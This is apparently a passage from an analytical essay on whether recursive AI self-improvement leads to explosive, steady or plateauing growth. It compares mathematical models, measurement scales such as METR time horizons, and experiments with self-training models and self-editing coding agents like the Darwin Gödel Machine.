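With A(0) = 1, a = 1 and p = 1.2, this gives 5 years again. The framework also rules out divergence if the rate stays below a constant multiple of some function of A for which Ord's integral is infinite, which is called the Osgood condition. Both A log A and ordinary exponential growth meet this condition, so the two papers' results agree for smooth growth.

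The framework also allows resources to respond to capability. Suppose software feedback alone gives p = 0.8, so growth is slower than exponential. If compute rises by 0.6% whenever capability rises by 1%, and progress rises by 0.5% whenever compute rises by 1%, the compute loop adds 0.3, for a total of 1.1, which is enough for divergence. This is why Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach explosive growth by combining loops.

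Limits on power and bandwidth work in the opposite direction by capping how much information a system can process per second. In the framework, this cap prevents divergence if the capability gained per unit of processing grows at most in proportion to A. A power cap alone does not mathematically rule out divergence, because the gain per unit might grow faster than that.

The biggest difference from Ord's theorem is that the framework's main results treat feedback as instantaneous. Its test can therefore predict divergence in a system with a minimum generation time, even though Ord's theorem shows that such a system cannot diverge. The prediction could still be useful for the period before the minimum starts to matter.

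Under the framework, p can be estimated from data by measuring by what percentage the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. A value above 1 over a sustained period counts as evidence for runaway growth if resource limits are not yet binding. Ord accepts a similar measurement as limited evidence, but says that singular growth, in which capability reaches infinity in finite time, depends on the whole future path of the curve. For example, if a system's growth rate rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, its measured p is above 1. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability does not reach infinity in finite time.

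## Accounts that describe the process without a measured quantity

Some of the best-known arguments about recursive self-improvement contain no equation. These process-based accounts describe the stages of the loop and the obstacles to it, but without a state variable they give no way to calculate the next gain. Writers have used them to predict an intelligence explosion or a slowdown, and to classify self-improving systems. Some researchers worry about the absence of firmer accounts, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that the field lacks even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

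Three questions help test a process-based account: which quantity changes, what the next gain depends on, and which observation would count against the account.

### Handing an AI its own design

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on recursive self-improvement starts by contrasting it with human progress. People have accumulated knowledge and found better ways of acquiring it, such as science, but the basic design of their brains has barely changed. An AI could treat the design of its own thinking as an engineering problem. If it found a better way to store and retrieve memories, it could use that method when it next tried to redesign itself. From this, Yudkowsky argues that self-improvement should either flatline or explode.

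In this account the quality of the system's thinking changes, and the next gain depends on it, but the essay doesn't say how strongly. The economist Robin Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on this point in the discussion of a follow-up essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Several factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth speeding up, Hanson noted, so "recursion" might mean the loop or it might mean the acceleration. Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. Adding a recursion, he wrote, means taking a function

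y = F(t)

and rewriting it as

dy/dt = F(y)

If y = e^t, for example, the new equation is dy/dt = e^y, and y goes to infinity in a finite time. He added that with sublinear returns the rewritten version would be slower than the original.

His own formula contradicts that last claim. If F is the square root, y reaches 10 after 100 units of time under the first equation. Under the second, a system that starts just above zero grows roughly as t²/4 and reaches about 2,500 in the same time. The second equation uses F to set the growth rate of y instead of its level, so y grows steadily even when F's output is flat.

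A different substitution fits his verbal argument better. Suppose a designer who thinks at a constant speed reaches a level of t^r after t years of thinking, where r is the returns ratio. Now let a designer at level A think A times as fast. Capability then grows linearly if r is 0.5, with the cube of time if r is 0.75, with the ninth power if r is 0.9, and exponentially if r is 1. It reaches infinity in finite time only if r is above 1. Many outcomes are therefore possible between a flatline and an explosion, and which one a system follows depends on r, which the essay never mentions.

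Yudkowsky suggested a good way to look for evidence. He asked how much progress at the chipmaker Intel would slow if its engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, rather than whether Intel is recursive. He guessed that the effect would be small. A commenter who had worked at Intel disagreed, saying that more computing power led to faster progress and that the relationship was probably close to linear. He estimated that engineers with computers from ten years in the future could complete design cycles hundreds of times faster, although he assumed no speed-up in the physical work of making transistors smaller. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known how heavily chip designers relied on physics simulations.

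In a related essay, quoted in a comment on *Hard Takeoff*, he made the more definite prediction that a discontinuity would come when an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do. A smooth handover of research from people to AI would be evidence against this prediction. The handover at Anthropic looks gradual so far, but Claude does none of its research there with full autonomy, so AI may not have reached the point he had in mind.

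### Headwinds and friction

Steve Newman, a software engineer, argues in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that the feedback loop "might converge rather than diverge". He gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. The research raises profits, but by too little to fund the next round.

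He expected similar difficulties to slow AI as it approached the level of elite researchers. It would have too few chips to test all its ideas, human writing would no longer be good enough as training data, and each change to a finely tuned system would take more effort and achieve less.

The widget example has a clear quantity, the return on each dollar reinvested, but Newman had no equivalent for AI. He guessed that fully automating AI research might multiply its workforce by 100, but he could imagine this either doubling the pace of progress for several years or only sustaining the existing pace a bit longer. He found both rapid acceleration and slow progress conceivable with superhuman AI researchers. Because his account allows all of these outcomes, it gives little reason to expect a slowdown.

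Newman's list of things to watch is more useful. It includes how fast AI improves relative to research spending, what level of research work AI does, how much models depend on human data, and how the cost of running them changes. The level of research work has clearly risen. Newman believed AI was doing only routine coding and some work on training data, and he said a move to tasks such as improving training algorithms would signal a surge in the thinking devoted to AI development. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has since begun designing new algorithms, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. But Newman considered such work necessary for a takeoff, not sufficient.

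He put the comparison with research spending first. He would count it as evidence against a takeoff if AI kept improving only with exponentially growing investment, because spending must level off eventually. Applying this test requires estimating how fast AI would have improved if spending had stayed the same.

Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, made the case for a slowdown again in March 2026. In *Lossy self-improvement* he accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, but he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He describes three sources of friction:

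- **Narrow research.** AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and a lower error does not always make a model more useful.
- **Too many similar agents.** Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and people have to direct them. One researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day.
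- **Resources and politics.** People decide which projects get money and chips. Lambert thinks this friction is small but will never go away.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, takes the problem of similar agents further, arguing that a closed loop without varied input breaks down because its agents converge on the same tasks. He compares the result to the noise heard when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Ord used the same comparison to explain how feedback makes growth speed up, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two outcomes.

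It is unclear what Lambert would count as evidence against his view. He expected rapid progress in 2026 and warned that the bottom of every S-curve feels like an exponential, so METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed fits his account as well as it fits Yudkowsky's. A fast takeoff within the next few years would refute Lambert's account, but that evidence would come too late to be useful as a warning.

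### Friction as a share of each gain

One way to make Lambert's account more precise is to treat friction as a loss between one system and its successor. Suppose that each system would improve on the last by 50% if nothing got in the way, but only a share s of the gain survives:

A(n+1) = A(n) + 0.5sA(n)

The systems in the table start at a level of 1.

| Share of each gain that survives | After 10 cycles | After 50 | After 100 | Shape of the curve |
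|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 58 | 638 million | 4 × 10^17 | Exponential |
| 40% | 6.2 | 9,100 | 83 million | Exponential |
| 10% + 30%/A | 3.5 | 43 | 523 | Almost linear, then exponential |
| 40%/A | 3 | 11 | 21 | Linear |
| 40%/A² | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.4 | Square root |

The translation shows that friction alone does not produce linear growth. If a constant 60% of each gain is lost, growth falls from 50% to 20% per cycle but is still exponential. For growth to be linear, the surviving share has to fall as capability rises, from 40% at a level of 1 to 4% at a level of 10 and 0.4% at a level of 100.

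Lambert expects losses to mount as developers add more agents and computing power, so he seems to have a falling share in mind. He doesn't say how quickly it falls or whether it ever stops. In the third row, the share levels off at 10%. That system is only slightly ahead of the linear one after ten cycles, but after 100 cycles it is about 25 times as capable.

The translation also shows that Burtsev and Lambert disagree about whether the surviving share rises or falls, which researchers could investigate. The share is close to Burtsev's operational closure, which rises towards 1 in his scenarios. Lambert's view requires the share to fall, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also allows for a fall if bottlenecks tighten as the volume of work grows.

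Measuring the share would require tracking improvements from one system to the next. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), evaluators would have to show that the successor inherits a change and uses it, and that the gain is still there when they test the successor.

However, a single share leaves out much of what Lambert wrote. Duplicated work, for instance, is a separate factor in the research-economics model, where it lowers λ. Growth in that model still accelerates if λ is greater than β, so even if Lambert is right that extra agents repeat one another's work, this may not prevent an explosion.

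His point about supervision leads to a different equation. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that workers cannot split limits how much faster they can finish it. If people must do 10% of the research at their usual speed, ten agents doing the rest speed up the whole job about 5.3 times, 1,000 agents speed it up 9.9 times, and no number of agents can speed it up more than ten times. If improvements don't get harder to find, capability then approaches linear growth at ten times the original speed. This supports Lambert's forecast, but only if the human share stays at 10%. If that share halves whenever capability doubles, the maximum speed doubles too, and growth can be exponential.

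The friction from narrow research fits worst of all, because an equation with only one kind of capability cannot represent it. An agent might reduce test error as far as possible and pass the full improvement on to its successor without making the successor any better at choosing experiments.

### Levels and types of self-improvement

Many classifications rank AI development by how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's history this way, from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents editing whole files. A September 2026 preprint by researchers in China proposes five levels in its discussion of what it would take to develop "the last AI built by humans". Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that people lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems increasingly identify their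 own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually improve how they improve.

AI companies also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement requires full autonomy (Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). If it doesn't, it has been happening for years, because researchers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Technologies often contribute to their own production, so meeting this looser definition is little evidence that growth will accelerate. Fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened yet. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

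A scale of autonomy measures who does the work, not necessarily how strong the feedback is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that a lab where people still do much of the work can pass on most of its gains if it evaluates and adopts AI's contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous system can pass on very little if its work keeps failing evaluation. A lab could therefore move up a level on the scale while its progress slowed.

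The five-level scheme also does not predict when a system will reach the next level or how much faster it will then improve. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the scheme describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

Other classifications sort self-improvement by its mechanism. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates changes to an AI's code, improvement through data, and gains from groups of AIs that specialise and divide the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* uses four categories of improvement and also covers how closed each loop is. These schemes don't predict a curve either, but they could help a modeller decide which loops need separate equations.

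Yampolskiy's distinction between ordinary self-improvement and the kind that also makes a system better at improving itself appears to predict more. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two kinds weak and strong, and holds that the weak kind, which stays within a fixed algorithmic framework, "inevitably" brings diminishing returns. But if a weak system kept making large gains, a supporter could reclassify it as strong. Ruling this out requires a way to tell whether a system has become better at improving itself without looking at the curve of its gains.

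*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a "swap test", in which researchers give an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors they produce. If the differences grow over repeated tests, the system's ability to improve is compounding. The paper found that only four of 26 studies claiming a better improvement procedure had compared the earlier and later versions under these conditions.

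### What one number leaves out

The best argument for process-based accounts is that capability has many dimensions. Suppose that AI research requires coding and good judgement about which experiments to run, and that A is the average of a system's scores for the two. One system scores 9 for coding and 1 for judgement, and another scores 5 for each, so A is 5 in both cases. If research output is the square root of the product of the two scores, the first system produces 3 units and the second produces 5. Their next gains will probably differ, so the value of A does not determine the next improvement, which means A is not a state variable.

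Bottlenecks also move as AI takes over some kinds of work before others. AI development needs people who study theory, write code, build large computing systems, find data and check that models are safe. Hindustan Times notes that AI may soon do all of a coder's typing but could take much longer to learn to negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. Designing algorithms had seemed relatively safe from automation until AlphaEvolve started doing it. An estimate of r made while coding is the bottleneck may be badly wrong once coding is fast and experiments or data limit progress.

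An account can also be testable without measuring capability. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes five "laws" of self-improvement and, for some of them, names an observation that would refute the law. One law is that a system's description of itself goes out of date whenever the system changes, so producing new descriptions limits the pace of improvement. A loop that kept improving while relying on old descriptions would refute it. Such an observation can show whether an obstacle exists, but researchers would also have to measure how much time the obstacle adds to find out whether it changes the shape of the improvement curve or only delays it.

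Modellers can answer the objection to using a single number by using several, as Tadepalli does with capability and efficiency. But each extra variable needs data, and a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any history. Process-based accounts are most useful when a modeller has to decide which parts of the process need their own variable.

### One story, several outcomes

These accounts are weak because each can fit an explosion, steady growth or a plateau until someone specifies how strong the feedback and the obstacles are. Chip design is an example, since better computers help engineers design better computers. Newman cites it as a feedback loop that never led to runaway growth. Yudkowsky had guessed that the feedback was weak. The former Intel employee thought it was strong, and said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times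 more complex.

All three could describe the loop in the same way but would predict different outcomes if the difficulty changed. For example, if new computers make design work 100 times faster, the cycle gets shorter only if the next chip is less than 100 times as hard to design.

By 2013 Yudkowsky himself was asking for more precise theories. *New report*, which announced his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists a project to formalise theories of the intelligence explosion and state how each relates to historical experience, so that evidence could rule some out.

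AI companies hold much of the information that such a project would need today. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic has published a figure for the work that Claude leads, which partly covers the first. The contribution of AI's ideas would be more useful for estimating the strength of the feedback, because AI can do a large share of the work without adding much to the next model.

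## Whether a curve's shape depends on how capability is measured

The positions in this dispute predict different curves, but a curve's shape depends partly on how capability is measured. Suppose a system's error rate on routine tasks starts at 10% and halves every year. The table shows its progress on four measures.

| Year | Reliability | Average tasks per failure | Number of nines | Chance of 100 correct tasks in a row |
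|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | 1.0 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 95% | 20 | 1.3 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 40 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 3 | 98.75% | 80 | 1.9 | 28% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 160 | 2.2 | 53% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 320 | 2.5 | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 640 | 2.8 | 86% |

Reliability rises by 5 percentage points in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 1.25 in the third, which looks like diminishing returns. The number of tasks per failure grows exponentially. The number of nines rises by a steady 0.3 a year. It is the base-10 logarithm of tasks per failure, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99% is two. The chance of 100 correct tasks in a row follows an S-curve, rising fastest in the fourth year. All four measures describe the same history, since anyone who knows one can calculate the other three.

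Which column matters depends on what the AI is used for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers who work with AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right, so she gains nothing more once accuracy is perfect. The other wants the agent to complete the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate, and that length has no maximum. For self-improvement, the most useful measure is the one that best predicts the next gain. If AI research required 100 steps without a mistake, the system in the table would be almost useless in its first year and improve enormously between the second and the fourth.

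Chess ratings raise the same problem. Ord points out that the Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. Papers that describe chess programs as improving only linearly use Elo, and could equally describe the same improvement as exponential growth in strength.

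The choice of scale also affects whether returns are logarithmic. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of several board games in which Elo rises by a roughly equal amount each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor, so returns measured in Elo are logarithmic. But a 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If ten times as much compute adds 400 points, strength measured by those odds is proportional to compute, and returns do not diminish.

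### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a system answers correctly. If the system keeps improving, its score must eventually flatten because it cannot exceed 100%. This limit comes from the benchmark, so the system's underlying ability may still be growing when its score flattens.

The ceiling also makes developers appear to converge. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed, where both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that the gap between the two eventually closes on any capped score. They also apply the comparison to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The bigger spender's lead keeps growing when measured by time horizon, but on the success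 rate for tasks of a fixed length, it grows for a while and then shrinks towards zero.

A capped score can also hide how much compute the last few points take. Fogelson and colleagues estimate, using a standard rule for how language models improve with training compute, that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Adding a nine to accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts errors tenfold and would take about 3 million times as much. Under this rule, the number of nines grows with the logarithm of compute, so returns diminish even on a scale with no ceiling. The rule leaves out better algorithms, which a self-improving system would be looking for.

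Scoring can create apparent jumps as well as apparent plateaus. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a pass mark can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, because small improvements do not register until a system is close to the mark. In the table, scores on a benchmark that required 100 correct tasks in a row would stay near zero for a year and then rise rapidly, although the error rate fell by the same proportion throughout. But not every jump is an artefact of scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during training.

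### Time horizons

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in the length of task a model completes. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that its errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. It completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

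H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, raising the per-step accuracy p from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the horizon H, from about 6.6 steps to 13.5. When accuracy is already 99%, raising it by only half a percentage point also doubles the horizon, from about 69 steps to 138.

Their experiments show that the assumption of a constant error rate is wrong. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models became less accurate as they went along. Accuracy fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier steps, which suggests that seeing errors makes a model more likely to make new ones. Larger models still had this problem, while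 models that reasoned before answering did not.

The formula therefore overestimates the horizon when errors lead to more errors, and can greatly underestimate it when a model corrects its mistakes. A change in how models handle mistakes could also make the horizon jump with little change in first-step accuracy.

Because the time horizon has no upper limit, it can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord compares it to the average time between failures. Suppose that a system's error rate starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a year. Its reliability rises in a straight line and reaches 100% in year 10. The average number of tasks per failure is

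A(t) = 100 / (10 − t)

which is 10 at the start, 20 in year 5, 100 in year 9 and infinite in year 10. This A satisfies dA/dt = A²/100, so its growth exponent is 2 and its growth is singular. But the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

An infinite METR horizon would similarly mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length, within the kinds of computer work that METR tests. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. He also doubts that a long horizon would shorten the generation time much, because the horizon measures how long a system can work, not how fast.

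The same multiple of a time horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems completed it, then compared that difficulty with the time people needed. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Over the full range of tasks, however, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

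A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into more research that AI can do. In Tadepalli's model, the effect depends on how common long tasks are. With his main estimate, doubling the horizon cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by about 60%. At the ends of his plausible range, the cut is 30% or 73%. The size of the cut affects whether the share shrinks fast enough to meet his second condition for lasting acceleration.

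### What survives a change of scale

Singular growth remains singular under many changes of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If A passes every finite level before some date, so does any measure similar to it, including its logarithm. For example, the system with p = 1.2 that starts at 1 diverges at year 5. The natural logarithm of its level is only about 8 after four years, and about 43 nine hours before the divergence, but it also becomes infinite at year 5.

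Reliability and tasks per failure are not similar in this sense, because tasks per failure becomes infinite when reliability reaches its limit of 100%. Ord calls this divergence a coordinate singularity, a term from physics, meaning that it comes from the choice of measure.

A plateau also remains a plateau when the scale changes, as long as its level is finite on both scales. A system stuck at 95% reliability is also stuck at 20 tasks per failure. But whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential depends on the scale. If A grows as e^(e^t), its logarithm grows as e^t, which is exponential, and the logarithm of that grows linearly.

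The growth exponent changes too. If dA/dt = kA^p and someone measures capability by B = A^c instead, with c positive, then

dB/dt = ckB^(1 + (p − 1)/c)

An exponent of 1.2 becomes 1.4 if B is the square root of A, and 1.1 if B is the square of A. Both values are above 1, and B diverges in year 5 either way. An estimate of p therefore means little without its scale, even when the conclusion about singularity is the same.

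Adding a constant to the scale distorts the curve more. The levels 1, 2 and 4 double at each step. Adding 10 turns them into 11, 12 and 14, which grow by 9% and then by 17%, so steady exponential growth appears to speed up. This problem affects the difficulty scale that Nguyen and Fithian estimate, which has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every difficulty and every ability would fit the data equally well, so percentage growth on that scale has no fixed meaning.

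The recursive reproduction number also depends on the scale. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines x as the logarithm of how many times cheaper a set of tasks has become. If the feedback that reaches the next system is 1.5 and the hardening is 2, the reproduction number is 0.75 and, without a delay, progress in x is slowing down. If we measure the same history by the cost reduction itself, e^x, each step in x is worth more as x rises, which offsets half of the hardening. The reproduction number becomes 1.5 and progress is speeding up. Anyone who claims that AI development has become self-amplifying therefore has to specify which measure of progress they mean.

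### Why early data cannot fix the end of the curve

Even if everyone agreed on a measure, its early values would be of little help in predicting where growth ends. The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves, all with k = 1 and a starting level of 1.

| Time | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 6.95 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.3 | 35.5 |
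| 6 | 403 | 388 | 80.3 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 6,878 | 99.6 |

At time 2, the system with a ceiling of 100 is only 6% below the exponential. In practice nobody knows k in advance, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. An exponential with k = 0.969 also reaches 6.95 at time 2, and it stays within 1.5% of the logistic curve until then. Tadepalli cites METR's estimate that the horizon's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161. That uncertainty is far greater than the 3% difference in k.

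METR's data has already led to a dispute of this kind. METR fitted an exponential, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had stopped accelerating in June 2025. Part of the difference comes from the scale on which they measured errors. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for an early model and a recent one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives early models with horizons of seconds or minutes almost no influence.

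This S-curve levels off at twice its height in June 2025. Horizons have since far exceeded that level, and METR estimates Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. The data therefore rules out that ceiling, though a higher one is still possible.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for its ability to reason before answering. A new component can keep overall growth close to exponential whenever an existing one levels off, but without another breakthrough, overall capability levels off too. This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. The latest model on METR's chart dates from May 2026, and METR's tasks cannot measure horizons beyond 16 hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and that predicting another breakthrough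 requires knowledge of the field.

Singular growth is even harder to establish from a finite record. The earlier system with p = 1.2 reaches a level of 3,125 after four years and, if the same rule continues, diverges a year later. Suppose a second system follows the same rule up to 3,125, but from then on improves at a rate of five times its level. The rate doesn't jump at the switch, because 3,125^1.2 is also five times 3,125. The second system reaches about 460,000 after five years and never becomes infinite. Because the two systems have identical histories for the first four years, no analysis of those years could tell them apart.

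Ord therefore concludes that returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the rule. Besides measuring the exponent, he suggests checking whether it is rising or falling and how far the generation time could shrink. The distinction between singular and other growth is robust to the choice of scale but very hard to test. It is easier to observe the speed of progress over the next few years, which does depend on the scale.

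### Measuring the feedback directly

Measuring the self-improvement loop directly avoids some of these problems. Generation time is the simplest measure, because everyone measures it in days. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report it, especially for training new models from scratch and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time of a benchmark is not a substitute for cycle length, because it also depends on how much capability each cycle adds. A cycle that doubles capability in one month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two months. If gains keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while cycles stay the same length, and Ord's theorem rules out singular growth in that case.

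*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also recommends measuring the share of potential gains that reaches successor systems and the effect of better AI on later research output. Suppose an AI-designed training method cuts costs by 20% in a trial, but the next model costs only 8% less to train because part of the method fails at full scale. The share of the gain that reached the successor is then about 40%.

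Measuring a model's effect on research output requires a comparison, because output might rise for other reasons, such as more chips or staff. As in the swap test, a lab could give an old model and a new one to similar teams with the same computing budget, then record the resources each team uses to reach the same result. Resource use has a natural zero, so a 20% reduction has a clear meaning. The choice of tasks still matters, and a test of routine engineering might miss a model's ability to find new research directions.

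Labs would also have to track how much harder each improvement is than the last, because rising difficulty can cancel a gain in productivity.

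## What experiments with self-improving systems show

Several research groups have built small versions of the self-improvement loop. In some, a model trains on its own answers. In others, AI agents edit their own code, change how a model is trained, or try to do AI research from start to finish. Each experiment lets some parts of the system change and holds others fixed. A fixed part can limit how much the system improves, so a plateau is evidence about the loop that was tested. A loop that can change more of its parts may behave differently.

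### Training on a model's own answers

In the simplest loop, a model generates text and the next model trains on it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeating this makes models worse, an effect they called model collapse. Rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in 0.1% of a model's output and the next model trains on 1,000 samples of it, there is a 37% chance that none of the samples contains the fact. The next model then never learns the fact, so it will also be missing from the text that later models train on.

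Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers usually add generated text to their existing data instead of replacing it. The researchers compared the two approaches in linear regression, a simple case where the error can be calculated exactly. Replacing the data adds the same amount of error every generation. If the data accumulates, the error added in generation n is proportional to 1/n², so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the error in the first generation.

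Accumulating data prevents a decline, but it does not make the model better than the data it started with. Improving on that data requires selecting the better outputs, so later research concentrated on loops in which a model generates several answers and trains on the ones it judges best. These loops depend on the model being better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. In 2025 Yuda Song and colleagues found that the gains usually ran out after two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. One cause was that the model's answers became less varied, so it had fewer distinct answers to choose from.

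*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) offers a mathematical account of why such loops level off. It tracks the model's uncertainty as a solver, U_s, and as a verifier, U_v, where lower is better. The gap between them drives improvement:

G = U_s − U_v

In a simplified version, both abilities improve in proportion to the gap:

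dU_s/dt = −αkG

dU_v/dt = −βkG

Here k sets the overall speed, and α and β set how much of the improvement goes to solving and to verifying. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −k(α − β)G

If α is greater than β, solving improves faster than verifying, so the gap shrinks exponentially and both abilities approach a limit. In the table's example, each round reduces the solver's uncertainty by 40% of the gap and the verifier's by 10%.

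| Round | Solver's uncertainty | Verifier's uncertainty | Gap | Solver's gain in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 | |
| 1 | 42 | 28 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 36.4 | 26.6 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Limit | 23.3 | 23.3 | 0 | 0 |

The solver and verifier reach a stable fixed point, as the convergence view predicts. The solver ends up better than the original verifier because the verifier also improves. A larger initial gap between the two leads to a better final solver.

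The convergence comes from the assumption that α is greater than β. If the verifier improved as fast as the solver, the gap would stay at 20, and the solver would gain 8 every round until its uncertainty could fall no further. If the verifier improved faster, the gains would grow. The paper does not derive its equations from how neural networks learn, which it calls intractable. It estimates the parameters from the first few rounds of training and uses them to predict the rest. A good fit supports the equations for the models in the experiment but does not show that every self-training loop must converge.

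The model's own judgement is the weak point in this loop, but some tasks allow a better check. A computer can run code against tests or check every step of a formal proof. AlphaZero learned from games whose rules determined the winner, so its verifier was exact from the beginning, and playing against itself gave it stronger opponents as it improved. Even an exact verifier stops helping once a model solves every problem in a fixed set on every attempt, because there are no failed attempts left to filter out. Plateaus in self-training are therefore good evidence that a model cannot keep improving on its own judgement and a fixed supply of problems, but weaker evidence that AI companies' progress will plateau, since companies can add new problems, external tests and larger models.

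### Agents that edit their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected success. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests each change instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit software. In each iteration, it selects agents from an archive and has them modify their own code. It then tests the new versions and archives every one that works, so an agent with a mediocre score can still become the ancestor of a better one.

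Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from changes to the scaffold.

In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, so the agents could get better at coding without getting better at modifying agents. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. Both runs used the same language model, so the model's limits don't explain the difference. This is some of the best experimental evidence for Yampolskiy's claim that a system can escape an early plateau by improving its ability to improve. It doesn't show that such systems can escape every plateau, because 80 iterations with one frozen model can't show what happens once no useful changes to the scaffold remain.

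The experiment also assumes that a better coding agent will be better at improving itself. Work on a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own test score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The system therefore estimates each agent's value from its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). This finding suggests that a coding score would make a poor state variable.

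The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot edit the rules that maintain its archive and choose which agents to modify. A later system, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for producing modifications editable as well. According to the *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems of this kind have made gains in several fields. These gains suggest that the agents learned more than how to pass one coding test, but do not show whether each round's gain was larger or smaller than the last.

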